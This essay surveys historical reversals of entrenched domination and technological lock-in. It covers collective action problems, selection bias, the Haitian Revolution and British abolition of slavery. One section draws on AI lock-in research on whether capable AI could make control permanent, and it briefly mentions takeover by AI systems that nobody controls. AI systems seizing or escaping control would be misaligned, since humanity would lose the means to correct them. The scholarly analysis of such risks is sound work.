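# Historical precedents for reversing entrenched domination and technological lock-in

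## What entrenched domination and lock-in are, and what can undo them

Entrenched domination is one group's control over another that the controlled group has no evident means of ending. Slavery, colonial rule and apartheid all fitted that description for long periods, and all lost their legal standing in nearly every place that had them. But the peoples whom settlers dispossessed in North America and Australia have recovered only fractions of their land. Technologies can produce a milder, related condition called lock-in, in which a society keeps using a standard, product or supplier that it would not choose again. Historians, political scientists and economists have studied how such systems end, and the question now also interests people who worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make some form of control permanent.

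### Domination, lock-in and reversal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard examples of domination: masters over slaves, tyrants over their subjects, and men over women in patriarchal societies. In each, the stronger party's power is in some sense unconstrained. A master may be kind, but he decides whether to be. Domination comes in degrees, and a person can be dominated even though nobody has total power over her. She can also be dominated when escape is possible. A tenant still depends on her landlord if she could leave him only by letting her children go hungry. Domination is "entrenched" when no way out is evident, though one may exist.

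Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it is very difficult or expensive, or because those with the power to change it will not. Reversal means that the controlled group, or the users of a technology, regain the ability to choose differently, whether or not they use it. A country that could switch to another gas supplier next winter but stays with the old one because its gas is cheap is no longer locked in. Partial reversal restores only some of the ability to choose.

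The two halves of the definition of lock-in describe different kinds of permanence. In one, nobody can reverse the outcome, even if everyone wants to. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. No later pope could have restored the Cathars' freedom of worship, because there were no Cathars left. In the other, the people in power could change the arrangement but choose not to, as when a parliament of slaveholders could vote to abolish slavery but keeps it. The philosopher William MacAskill, who tells the Cathars' story in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), counts rulers who keep making the same choice among the central cases of lock-in, and he objects that a definition based on impossibility leaves them out.

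On any given day, people living under domination may not be able to tell whether change is impossible or their ruler is only refusing it. The difference affects what could help them, because a refusal can end when the ruler dies or reconsiders. Refusal can also turn into impossibility. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses those years to secure itself for another twenty, and uses the twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

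*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. The paper analyzes whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human) would make very stable institutions possible. It says that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability. Uncertainty here is that of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations, a condition meant to exclude uncertainty that comes from mere ignorance.

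They prefer this to the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, where lock-in means that key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Ord's definition leaves unclear who must find the change almost impossible, which is a problem when somebody has designed the beings in charge to dislike it. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society in one person's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument. MacAskill adopts their definition anyway, and adds that the words "notable" and "significantly" leave no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence.

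By this definition, a ruler's ambition to last forever matters very little. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and put up monuments with names that promised eternity. After his death, the old religion gradually returned and many of the monuments came down. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. But the definition is hard to apply strictly to the past, because there was no hyper-informed observer. Historians can see that a system persisted, which is weaker than knowing that it was bound to.

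### When loss of control is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as a condition in which people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of their civilization and realistic means of restoring it are permanently absent. They use "meaningful influence" to mean a practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise arrangements. Such influence does not require people to supervise every action, and a population could lose it while remaining large, healthy and prosperous.

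Their preprint concerns humanity as a whole, but both conditions carry over to a single conquered people. Without the condition about restoration, the term would cover every military occupation and every regency, including those that ended within a few years. Sienicki and Sienicki say that dependence, temporary delegation or a limited interruption of control is not enough. They also hold that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish permanence, because the estimate describes somebody's uncertainty. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why each realistic route to recovery is closed.

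### Why the ruled seldom rise together

The most obvious way to undo entrenched domination is for the ruled to refuse to obey all at once, since they usually outnumber their rulers. A collective action problem often stops them, meaning that all would gain if enough people acted, but anyone who acts alone loses.

Suppose a landlord takes 100 coins a year from each of 1,000 tenants. If at least 600 of them refuse in the same year, the levy collapses for everybody, including those who never joined. Refusing costs a tenant the equivalent of 20 coins in fines and beatings, whatever the outcome. If all 1,000 refuse, each comes out 80 coins ahead, so every tenant has reason to want a strike. One tenant, deciding for herself, faces these results:

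| Other tenants who refuse | Her gain if she refuses | Her gain if she stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 598 or fewer | −20 | 0 |
| exactly 599 | +80 | 0 |
| 600 or more | +80 | +100 |

Refusing is the better choice only when exactly 599 others refuse. On average, it pays only if she puts the chance of that above one in five (the cost of 20 divided by the gain of 100). With 999 other tenants, each independently 60 percent likely to refuse, the chance is under 3 percent. So she stays out of the strike, and so does everyone who reasons as she does. Even a unanimous strike would be unstable, because each striker could gain 20 coins by leaving it.

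Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied this reasoning to revolt. If success benefits everyone and one person's effort hardly affects it, a self-interested person stays at home, and revolutions should not happen. The same problem can keep a society using a harmful product even when no tyrant imposes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of drivers who would all gain from cleaner air if each paid a bit extra for a less polluting car.

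Revolutions do happen, so some of the assumptions must fail in practice. For one, refusing becomes less dangerous as more people do it. A landlord with fifty thugs can punish ten strikers thoroughly but 600 hardly at all, so each new striker makes it a little safer for the next to join, and protest can cascade. Rewards also differ between people. A colonel who expects to become a minister has a private reason to act, so by Tullock's logic palace coups should be more common than popular uprisings. People also invent ways to make collective action easier. *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion*, a study of 18th-century merchant sailors, divides the difficulty into a "participation problem" (nobody wants to join) and a "first-mover problem" (nobody wants to lead). The sailors responded with the round robin, a written pledge signed in a circle so that a captain could not tell who had signed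 first.

### What to ask of a system that looks permanent

Because the ruled often fail to act together, whether domination ends depends heavily on their circumstances. Finnveden and colleagues list four sources of past instability in states, without claiming that the list is complete: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. The following questions divide these sources a little more finely and extend them to technologies.

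- Did the rulers depend on the ruled for labour, taxes, soldiers or administrators? A planter whose slaves stop work loses his harvest. A settler who wants only the land loses nothing when its inhabitants withhold their labour.
- Could the coercive apparatus defect? The term covers the soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders by force. They defect when they refuse those orders or change sides.
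- Was there an outside power, meaning a state or force beyond the ruler's control that could arm, shelter or liberate the ruled?
- Could the power gap close? This is the difference in weapons, organization and knowledge between rulers and ruled.
- Did the rulers die, divide or change their minds?
- For a technology, was there a substitute that could do the same work, at a switching cost (in money, effort or disruption) that users could bear?
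- Was there an authority able to impose the change on everyone? This matters most where network effects hold, since a standard that is worth more to each user the more people use it gives nobody a reason to leave first.

The answers depend on one another. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that a regime's essential supporters started, or could have stopped but allowed, from rebellions that could succeed even if those supporters stayed loyal. A wide power gap rules out the second kind, so the ruled have to wait for the regime's supporters to defect. Even then, defection may not free anyone. Finnveden and colleagues note that coups sometimes increase stability by stopping a leader from making changes.

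An outside power can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were so obviously richer and happier.

The evidence is mixed on how much a ruler's death matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Against this, Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Both can be right. Most dictators may lose power in other ways long before old age, so ending aging would barely raise the average. But in the few regimes strong enough to keep a leader until he dies, which also look the most permanent, his death is the main chance of change.

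Some authors expect capable AI to remove most of these openings. Capable AI here means systems that can do nearly all cognitive work, and direct physical work, at least as well as people. Finnveden and colleagues, and later MacAskill, argue that a regime served by such systems could do without the human supporters, mortal leaders and tolerated rivals through whom past regimes fell. Finnveden and colleagues present this mainly as a claim about what would be feasible. It assumes that people learn to make AI systems pursue the goals set for them, and their analysis does not cover how stable the world would be after a takeover by AI systems that nobody controls. The strength of the comparison with past regimes depends on how much each opening contributed to past reversals, which is hard to judge because the historical record is a biased sample.

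### The trouble with famous cases

Scholars of revolution repeatedly study the same few events. Beck (2017), in *The Comparative Method in Practice*, collected all 148 comparative case studies of revolution that his search found for the years 1970 to 2009. Twelve events made up 39 percent of the cases, and 191 other events made up the rest. Nicaragua's 1979 revolution appeared in more than a quarter of the studies. Only 65 of the studies explained their choice of cases. The twelve events include El Salvador and Guatemala, where insurgents did not take power, so fame does not track success perfectly. But anyone who reads widely about revolutions will still encounter the famous ones far more often than revolts that achieved little.

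*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) explains how this damages inference. A researcher who studies only two countries with the same outcome can find out what they have in common, but not whether countries without the outcome share those features. In Geddes's first example, scholars who looked at Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico saw fast growth and tightly controlled labour in all five, and many concluded that controlling labour helped growth. When Geddes scored labour repression across a much larger set of developing countries, the relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative.

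Geddes's second example is closer to the subject of domination. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a study based on France, Russia and China, Theda Skocpol argued that foreign military pressure had contributed to nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes examined nine Spanish-American countries that she judged to have the social structure Skocpol's theory requires: landowners with independent wealth and political power, and self-governing peasant villages. She looked for lost wars that brought invasion or loss of territory, and for revolutions within the following twenty years. Seven defeats were not followed by a revolution. The only one that was occurred in Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had its revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without any such defeat.

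Geddes concluded that Skocpol's argument was in doubt, while conceding that her countries were not a random sample and that her measure of threat was crude. Her figures can also be read more favorably to Skocpol. One defeat in eight preceded a revolution, or about 12 percent. Nine countries with some 165 years of independence each make roughly 75 twenty-year periods, and the 67 or so that did not follow a defeat contained two revolutions, or about 3 percent. Defeat might therefore have quadrupled the chance of revolution. Bolivia alone is too little evidence for that conclusion, but a condition can fail to produce a reversal most of the time and still make one considerably more likely. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney 1996) argues more broadly that the warnings about selection bias are sound, but that the critics who issue them at times misunderstand what the case studies were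 trying to explain.

A study's end date can mislead as badly as its choice of cases. Geddes describes an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman that followed inflation in Chile up to 1961. Inflation had just dropped from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 and then 10 percent, and Hirschman suggested that the country's quarrelling groups would come to see that the contest driving up prices was futile. Geddes extended the data to 1972 and found no sign that they had. The low figures resulted from the stabilization programme of one conservative president, who was elected with 31 percent of the vote.

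Reversals can likewise fail to last, and systems of control that have lasted so far may still end. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that anyone who measures a failure to recover by some date report only that. For example, if a people has not regained its land by 2026, a researcher can report that it had not done so by then, but calling the loss permanent would require showing what blocks each way of regaining the land.

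## The Haitian Revolution and the slave revolts that failed

Enslaved people in the Americas revolted many times, but only one revolt ended with former slaves ruling the country. Historians have identified more than a hundred armed slave rebellions there, and a similar number of conspiracies that never led to fighting, according to *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, a survey published by the French national library (BnF) in 2022. A typical revolt involved a few dozen people. About fifteen involved 1,000 or more enslaved people, all of them in the Caribbean and nearly half in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) between 1791 and 1793.

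In *Slave rebellion during the Age of Revolution* (2011), the historian David Geggus lists roughly 180 revolts and conspiracies from 1776 to 1848, a number he calls a minimum. The list has almost as many entries for the United States (25) as for Brazil (27), which he attributes to the United States having more local newspapers. White interrogators may have imagined some of the conspiracies. These gaps and errors affect the count of small plots, but a successful revolution like Haiti's would almost certainly have been recorded.

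### How masters contained revolts

Many plots ended before any fighting began. The slaves of one colony often came from many different African peoples, which made it hard to organize them, and an informer could win his own freedom. The authorities also punished rebels so harshly that few others wanted to try. More than 4,000 slaves revolted in Barbados in 1816; 120 died in the revolt, and the authorities executed another 144 afterward. Virginia executed 25 people in 1800 over a conspiracy in Richmond that never became a revolt. Running away was less dangerous, and BnF suggests that it reduced the pressure to revolt.

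A few free people of African descent led slave revolts, but many more served in the militias that put revolts down, and some owned slaves themselves. Militiamen of mixed descent betrayed conspiracies in Maracaibo, Cartagena and Havana.

Regular troops from Europe backed up the militias. Geggus finds that the three largest revolts in the British Caribbean and the Saint-Domingue rising of 1791 all came soon after the local garrison had been weakened. During the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France, Britain filled its islands with soldiers, and slaves there seldom rebelled on their own. In Cuba, garrisons shrank during the same wars because Spain could not get reinforcements across the sea, and revolts increased. Garrison strength seems to have mattered more than any general disorder that war brought.

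### Revolts aboard slave ships

Captives on the Atlantic crossing faced an even harsher version of the same problem. PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* notes that they often outnumbered the crew but were unarmed and chained. Even so, they revolted on about one ship in ten, according to the historian Rebecca Hall, whose work with captains' logs and voyage databases Jones describes in *Into the Depths* (2022).

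Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, attribute the rarity of revolts to a collective action problem. Crews tortured and killed conspirators, while a successful revolt would free even the captives who had stayed out of it. Using data on voyages from 1750 to 1775, they argue that captives could overcome this problem more easily when there were fewer of them, when fewer were men, and when they had more in common. A larger group is stronger, but each additional fighter is less likely to decide the outcome, so each person has less reason to take the risk. Hall also found revolts more likely on ships with more women, who often led them.

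Crews suppressed nearly all revolts aboard slave ships. *The Slave Ship Manuscripts of Captain Joseph B. Cook* reconstructs one example, the 1793–94 voyage of the Rhode Island brig *Nancy*, which carried 121 captives across the Atlantic and whose crew put down a revolt. Even failed revolts cost the traders money. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* reports the historian David Richardson's finding that fear of revolt led traders to take precautions such as doubling their crews. Richardson estimates that this extra expense kept about one million Africans from being shipped, compared with the 11 million or more whom traders did embark. The estimate is rough because it depends on how many voyages the traders would have made at a lower cost.

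### Curaçao in 1795 and Demerara in 1823

On land, a revolt could draw in thousands of people and still achieve little. In August 1795 a slave named Tula led perhaps 2,000 others in revolt on the small Dutch island of Curaçao. France had abolished slavery in its colonies the year before, and French troops had since occupied the Netherlands, so Tula could argue that the French decree applied to Curaçao too. He claimed to be in contact with André Rigaud, a general of mixed descent in Saint-Domingue, and took Rigaud's name. No army came to help him, and the authorities executed 29 slaves.

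In 1800 troops from the French Caribbean landed on Curaçao, and most of the island's slaves rose again. But the French told the Dutch administration they would not interfere with slavery. Any survivors of Tula's revolt had to wait more than sixty years for their freedom.

As many as 12,000 slaves revolted in August 1823 in Demerara, a British colony on the South American mainland. They wrongly believed that the government in London had abolished slavery and that local officials were hiding the law, and they demanded that the officials enforce it. The colony's forces killed about 220 slaves, and the authorities executed 33.

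Slaves made similar claims in more than twenty revolts and conspiracies between 1789 and the early 1830s. Such rumours could make rebellion look safer, because slaves who thought the king was on their side expected less resistance and more people to join them. The rumours could also mislead them about their position. Geggus notes that revolts of this kind often began as strikes in which slaves hoped to bargain, but bargaining works badly when the other side can wait for troops. Many historians think the restraint of the Demerara rebels won sympathy for the antislavery movement in Britain. If so, the revolt helped by influencing British voters and politicians after it had failed in the colony.

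### How Saint-Domingue became Haiti

Saint-Domingue in 1789 had about 452,000 slaves, 40,000 whites and 28,000 free people of colour, so the enslaved outnumbered everybody else by more than six to one. Their labour was also extremely valuable to France. The colony supplied half of Europe's tropical produce in the late 1780s, according to the historian Philippe Girard's study of the French navy's part in the later war.

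The French Revolution split the colony's masters. White radicals quarrelled with white conservatives, and free men of colour, many of them slaveholders, demanded equality with whites. The slaves of the northern plain rose in August 1791, just as a civil war between whites and free men of colour was beginning and soon after half the garrison had been deported. Geggus lists more than 100,000 people in this revolt, though he warns that figures for the largest revolts tend to include everyone who lived in rebel territory.

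The rebels had few weapons, and their opponents soon drove them off the plain and into the mountains, but could not defeat them there. In negotiations, the rebel leaders asked for freedom only for themselves and their families, which angered their followers. The white colonists refused even that. France sent 12,000 soldiers in 1792, but tropical fevers quickly left the force unable to fight.

In 1793 whites and free men of colour joined forces, and for the first time the rebels looked as though they might lose. Then France went to war with Britain and Spain. French troops could no longer cross the Atlantic safely, and Spain, which held the eastern part of the island, invaded and recruited the rebels as soldiers. In August Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, a French commissioner with an abolitionist past, abolished slavery in the north in a desperate attempt to keep the colony French. The government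 in Paris abolished it in all French colonies in February 1794.

Toussaint Louverture, who had been freed from slavery before the revolution, fought for Spain until 1794, when he joined the French. Britain occupied part of the colony for five years but had left by the end of 1798. It sent more than 20,000 soldiers there, according to Geggus's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*. Louverture then ruled Saint-Domingue. He professed loyalty to France while expelling its agents and signing treaties with Britain, and in 1801 he issued a constitution that made him governor for life.

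Napoleon Bonaparte, by then the ruler of France, used a truce with Britain to send General Charles Leclerc on an expedition against Louverture. The expedition arrived in the spring of 1802 with two-thirds of the French navy. Louverture's general Henri Christophe burned the main northern port, Cap Français, rather than hand it over, but several other generals joined Leclerc immediately, according to Island Luminous, an online history of Haiti. Louverture surrendered that spring, and Christophe and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, another leading general, entered French service. In June Leclerc deported Louverture to France, where he died in prison the next year.

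France had come close to winning when yellow fever broke out among Leclerc's men that summer and news arrived that another French force had restored slavery in Guadeloupe. Girard writes that historians have usually believed Bonaparte meant to do the same in Saint-Domingue from the start. Bonaparte's plan for the expedition did not mention slavery, though Girard thinks a quick victory could have tempted him to go back on emancipation. The news from Guadeloupe convinced black soldiers in French service that he intended to restore slavery in Saint-Domingue too. In October 1802 most of the officers of colour defected to the rebels.

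Leclerc now called for killing almost the entire black population. At Cap Français the French drowned up to 4,000 people, including a whole unit of their own colonial troops. In *French Atrocities during the Haitian War of Independence*, Girard (2013) explains such massacres mainly as a local response to military trouble, and Bonaparte preferred to deport selected leaders. The killings gave black soldiers who had stayed loyal strong reason to leave. Leclerc died of yellow fever in November, and his successor, Donatien de Rochambeau, continued the massacres.

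Nessler points out in *The Rochambeau Genocide* that until late spring 1803 the rebel factions had fought one another as much as they fought the French. They united under Dessalines because of Rochambeau's cruelty. Britain returned to war with France that May, blockaded the ports and sold ammunition to the rebels. In November Dessalines won the battle of Vertières, outside Cap Français, and Rochambeau sailed away with 3,900 soldiers, whom the British promptly captured. Dessalines proclaimed the independence of Haiti on 1 January 1804.

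### How many men France lost

Accounts of Leclerc's expedition disagree widely on its size, partly because they count different things, though specialists' figures are more consistent than they first appear. A common figure is 31,000 soldiers, but this is too low for the whole campaign because reinforcements kept arriving until June 1803.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 19,500 | soldiers in the first squadrons, winter 1801–02 | sum of Girard's figures |
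| 44,000–48,000 | men sent from late 1801 to spring 1803 | Nessler |
| about 7,000 | men remaining at the end of summer 1803 | Nessler |
| at least 32,000 | soldiers and sailors listed as dead in an incomplete register | Girard |
| 50,000–60,000 | all deaths on the French side | Girard |

By Nessler's figures, 37,000 to 41,000 men had died, deserted or gone home by the end of that summer. Girard counts another 8,000 dead sailors. If nearly all the missing soldiers died, the total is 45,000 to 49,000 deaths, just below Girard's range. His higher totals may include local troops or others whom Nessler leaves out. A reasonable estimate is about 50,000 deaths, far more of them from fever than from combat.

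### Which conditions were necessary

Because only one of these revolts succeeded, nobody can prove that any particular condition was necessary. But the failed revolts show which conditions were not enough, and the moments when the Saint-Domingue rebels nearly lost show what saved them.

The size of the enslaved population does not by itself explain the Haitian Revolution's success. Enslaved people made up about 70 percent of the Caribbean population in 1790, but the other large revolts in the region failed. A recent influx of Africans does not explain much either. The 1791 revolt began in the part of Saint-Domingue with the largest share of locally born slaves, and locally born slaves provided most of its leaders. In *Kongomania and the Haitian Revolution*, Geggus also rejects the claim that most of the colony's African-born people had arrived in the preceding ten years.

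The historian Eugene Genovese gave more weight to ideas. In *From Rebellion to Revolution*, first published in 1979, Genovese (1992) argues that earlier rebels mainly wanted to escape slave society, whereas Louverture claimed for slaves the same rights that the French Revolution had claimed for citizens. He believed this turned slave revolts into demands for general liberty.

Geggus objects that Genovese found only one plausible example besides Haiti, a revolt at Coro in Venezuela in 1795. The Saint-Domingue rebels of 1791 rarely spoke of rights and instead said the king had freed them. Louverture used royalist language until 1793. Much of the evidence that slaves invoked the "rights of man" comes from a document that Geggus considers almost certainly a forgery.

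This is a serious problem for Genovese's account of how the revolution began, but it matters less for how the revolution ended. By 1802 the people of Saint-Domingue had lived without legal slavery for eight years or more, and thousands of them fought to prevent its return. They knew from experience what they were defending, whether or not they had read any French philosophy.

The environmental historian J. R. McNeill treats disease as central in *Mosquito Empires* (2010), arguing that yellow fever, together with the resistance of the former slaves, made it impossible for France to regain control. People who survive yellow fever are immune for life, and most long-term residents had already had it, unlike soldiers newly arrived from Europe.

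*Yellow Fever in the 1790s* (Geggus 1979) explains why armies did so badly. A mosquito can pick up the virus only from a person who lacks immunity and pass it on only to another such person. If one resident in ten lacks immunity, a mosquito that bites two people at random has a one in a hundred chance of biting two who lack it. If a newly landed army raises the share to one in two, the chance rises to one in four. Crowding the soldiers into ports, where the mosquitoes lived, made the outbreaks worse. At a hospital in Jamaica, the death rate among fever patients rose from 14 percent in 1792 to 59 percent in 1794.

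Disease was only one reason the French lost. Leclerc's doctors told him to isolate the sick, drain stagnant water and station troops in cooler places. He ignored their advice, which Girard thinks would have worked even though the doctors had the wrong theory of the disease. He also kept his ships in port, where their crews died. Fever also takes time to destroy an army, so if Louverture's generals had all surrendered in February, the French might have disarmed the colony before summer.

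Guadeloupe is the best comparison with Saint-Domingue. Its slaves also gained their freedom in 1794, and many fought to keep it in 1802. Yellow fever killed the French commander there as well. France still won and restored slavery, which lasted until 1848. Guadeloupe was much smaller, so the French could defeat its defenders before disease did as much damage.

Of the explanations for Haiti's success, the role of outside powers has the strongest evidence. France's war with Britain and Spain rescued the rebels in 1793, and its peace with Britain made Leclerc's expedition possible. The British blockade of 1803 then cut off his successor. War did not usually help slaves, as the large garrisons in the British islands show. Geggus concludes that it helped only where a warring state deliberately encouraged revolt, as Spain did when it enlisted the Saint-Domingue rebels.

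None of these states reliably supported the slaves. Britain spent five years trying to conquer Saint-Domingue before it helped the rebels there. Louverture did not reliably support slaves elsewhere either. When French officials planned a slave rising in Jamaica in 1799, he secretly warned the British because he feared they would blockade his ports.

### Recognition and its price

Independence did not give most Haitians control over their own work. Dessalines, who had been a slave, kept the plantations running with forced labour, though people were no longer bought and sold. The new state also remained dependent on foreign powers, and France refused to recognize it for 21 years.

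In 1825 the French king, Charles X, offered to recognize Haiti in return for 150 million gold francs to compensate the former colonists. This meant that people who had freed themselves, and their children, would pay their former owners. Haiti agreed. France lowered the sum to 90 million francs in 1838, but Haiti did not finish paying off the resulting debt until 1947.

By the definitions used here, the end of slavery was a full reversal, since neither France nor any Haitian ruler brought it back. National independence was closer to a partial reversal. Haitians could choose their own government, but for more than a century part of their income went toward paying for their independence from France.

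## How slaveholding societies abolished slavery by law

Haiti's slaves ended slavery by defeating an army, but in most of the Americas legislators who had never been slaves abolished it by law, against the wishes of many owners. Britain is the best-studied case. At the start of the 19th century its ships carried more slaves across the Atlantic than all other countries' ships combined, yet in 1833 its Parliament voted to free more than 800,000 people.

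### The campaign against the slave trade

By the mid-18th century most Britons considered slavery wrong, but almost none of them acted against it. In 1787 a mostly Quaker group founded a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. They campaigned only against the trade because they expected slavery itself to decline once planters could no longer buy replacements from Africa. Thomas Clarkson, an Anglican, made the campaign his life's work, and William Wilberforce led it in Parliament.

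The committee's supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions in 1791–92. These carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of Britain's adult men, according to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999). The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved the bill. War with revolutionary France then made any reform look dangerous, and the revolt in Saint-Domingue added to the alarm.

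Napoleon's restoration of slavery in 1802 allowed the British to oppose the slave trade as patriots. In January 1806 the prime minister, William Pitt, died, and several long-standing abolitionists joined the next government. Slavery had nothing to do with their coming to power. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition was one of the few things these ministers could get done together. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and the government fell within weeks.

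### The Jamaican revolt and the reformed Parliament

The ban did not make planters treat their slaves better, so in 1823 the abolitionists began a second campaign, for emancipation. The government responded with vague promises and milder rules for the colonies. Bennett and Dawkins, writing for History & Policy, blame much of the delay on the West India lobby, a group of colonial agents, merchants and plantation owners.

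Just after Christmas 1831, slaves in western Jamaica refused to go back to work without wages. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned a strike, but it grew into a revolt of tens of thousands of people. Militias led by planters killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. The authorities hanged Sharpe. Parliamentary enquiries then drew attention to the owners' brutality and the danger of another revolt, as MoneyWeek's *28 August 1833* recounts. Thomas Buxton, who now led the abolitionists in the Commons, warned that without emancipation the colonies would face civil war and the English people would side with the slaves.

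After two years of economic depression, riots and fear of revolution, the Reform Act of 1832 abolished many parliamentary seats that rich patrons controlled and gave the vote to more of the urban middle class. Only one man in seven could vote even then, but the new voters included many Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), who were the most committed opponents of slavery. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 6 percent of adults, yet Dissenters were about 21 percent of the electorate. Kaufmann and Pape report that between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats in the next election. The number of firm supporters of the West India lobby in the 658-member House of Commons fell from between 35 and 56 in the mid-1820s to between 12 and 19.

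It is hard to say how much the Jamaican revolt contributed to abolition, because it came so close to parliamentary reform. The Demerara revolt of 1823 had also won sympathy in Britain, but the unreformed Parliament did not abolish slavery. The Jamaican revolt probably would not have led to abolition without a Parliament that was ready to respond. Abolitionists still had to press the reformed Parliament to act. In May 1833 they delivered petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain, and the Slavery Abolition Act became law that August.

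### Paying the owners

Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. HM Treasury (2018) confirmed that this was about 40 percent of the government's spending in 1833. When the Act took effect in August 1834, only children under six became free immediately, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). All other enslaved people covered by the Act became "apprentices", who had to work for the same master without pay for up to six more years. The Act did not apply to India or St Helena.

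Most abolitionists opposed compensating slaveholders, since they denied that anyone could rightfully own a person. But wealthy landowners still dominated Parliament, and they did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment.

The government raised the compensation money more easily than its share of the budget suggests. It borrowed £15 million from a group of London financiers and paid the other £5 million in government stock (Anson and Bennett, 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*). Britain already owed about £800 million, mostly from its wars, so compensation added only 2.5 percent to the national debt. Payments averaged about £25 for each person freed. The government made more than 40,000 awards, according to the course text on Achieving the Dream. The bishop of Exeter and three business partners received £12,700 for 665 slaves.

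Bennett and Dawkins note that contemporaries valued the owners' total compensation at about £47 million. If that estimate was right, the unpaid labour of apprenticeship was worth some £27 million, and the slaves themselves provided more than half of what the owners received for freeing them.

Abolitionists soon argued that the owners had cheated the country by taking the £20 million and keeping their slaves in all but name. In March 1838, 215 of the 484 MPs who voted supported ending apprenticeship at once, though the leaders of both parties opposed it. After more petitions and public meetings, the government gave in, and apprenticeship ended that August.

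### Why Britain turned against slavery

The economic explanation comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable and because belief in free markets had spread since American independence. He also thought that slavery had provided starting capital for the Industrial Revolution, and that the new industrialists then had an interest in destroying slavery.

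Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) challenged the claim that Britain's slave economy was already in decline when Britain banned the slave trade, and the figures support Drescher. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic from 1791 to 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The decline came after the ban, when sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter over 35 years while rival slave economies more than tripled theirs.

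Williams's economic explanation fits the 1833 abolition of slavery better than the 1807 ban on the slave trade. Slavery had become less profitable in some colonies by 1833, and Brown gives Barbados as an example. But the ban on importing slaves had caused part of that decline, so the decline cannot explain why Britain imposed the ban. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it was no longer profitable.

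In the essay *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, the historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023) says that the part of Williams's argument about free-market ideas has lasted better. But it too has a difficulty, because belief in free markets could lead people either to reject slavery or to buy the cheapest sugar. In 1846, Parliament stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than British sugar, a victory for free trade that increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

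If abolition was bad for business, it needs another explanation. Brown's explanation in *Moral Capital* (2006) begins with the American War of Independence. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about it at first, but the quarrel made slavery a political issue. After losing the war, Britons wondered what was wrong with their empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show personal or national virtue. Quakers could also use the campaign to affirm their distinct identity, and evangelicals could use it to make piety fashionable. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says these other purposes did not make people insincere. He thinks people seldom act on a moral belief until it connects with something else they care about.

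The timing supports him. The campaign began while the slave trade was flourishing, four years after the peace of 1783. But the war cannot explain why abolitionists won when they did, because the same campaign failed for years before it succeeded.

Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on religion and party politics. Many Dissenters believed that God would punish Britain for slavery. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church, which denied Dissenters various rights, as parts of one corrupt system. Dissenters never came near a majority, but their share of the electorate was larger than the gap between the main parties, which was 4 to 16 percent of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857. Even politicians who didn't care about slaves therefore had good reason to please antislavery voters.

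A committed minority of voters was therefore enough to bring about abolition if rulers were competing for their votes, even when most rulers' moral views had not changed.

### What suppressing the trade cost Britain

After 1807 Britain also tried to stop other countries from trading in slaves. It stationed warships off West Africa, bribed and threatened governments, and continued until Cuba banned imports in 1867. About 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mainly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, at roughly 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. They reached this figure by adding up eight kinds of loss:

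| Loss | Yearly average, percent of national income |
|---|---|
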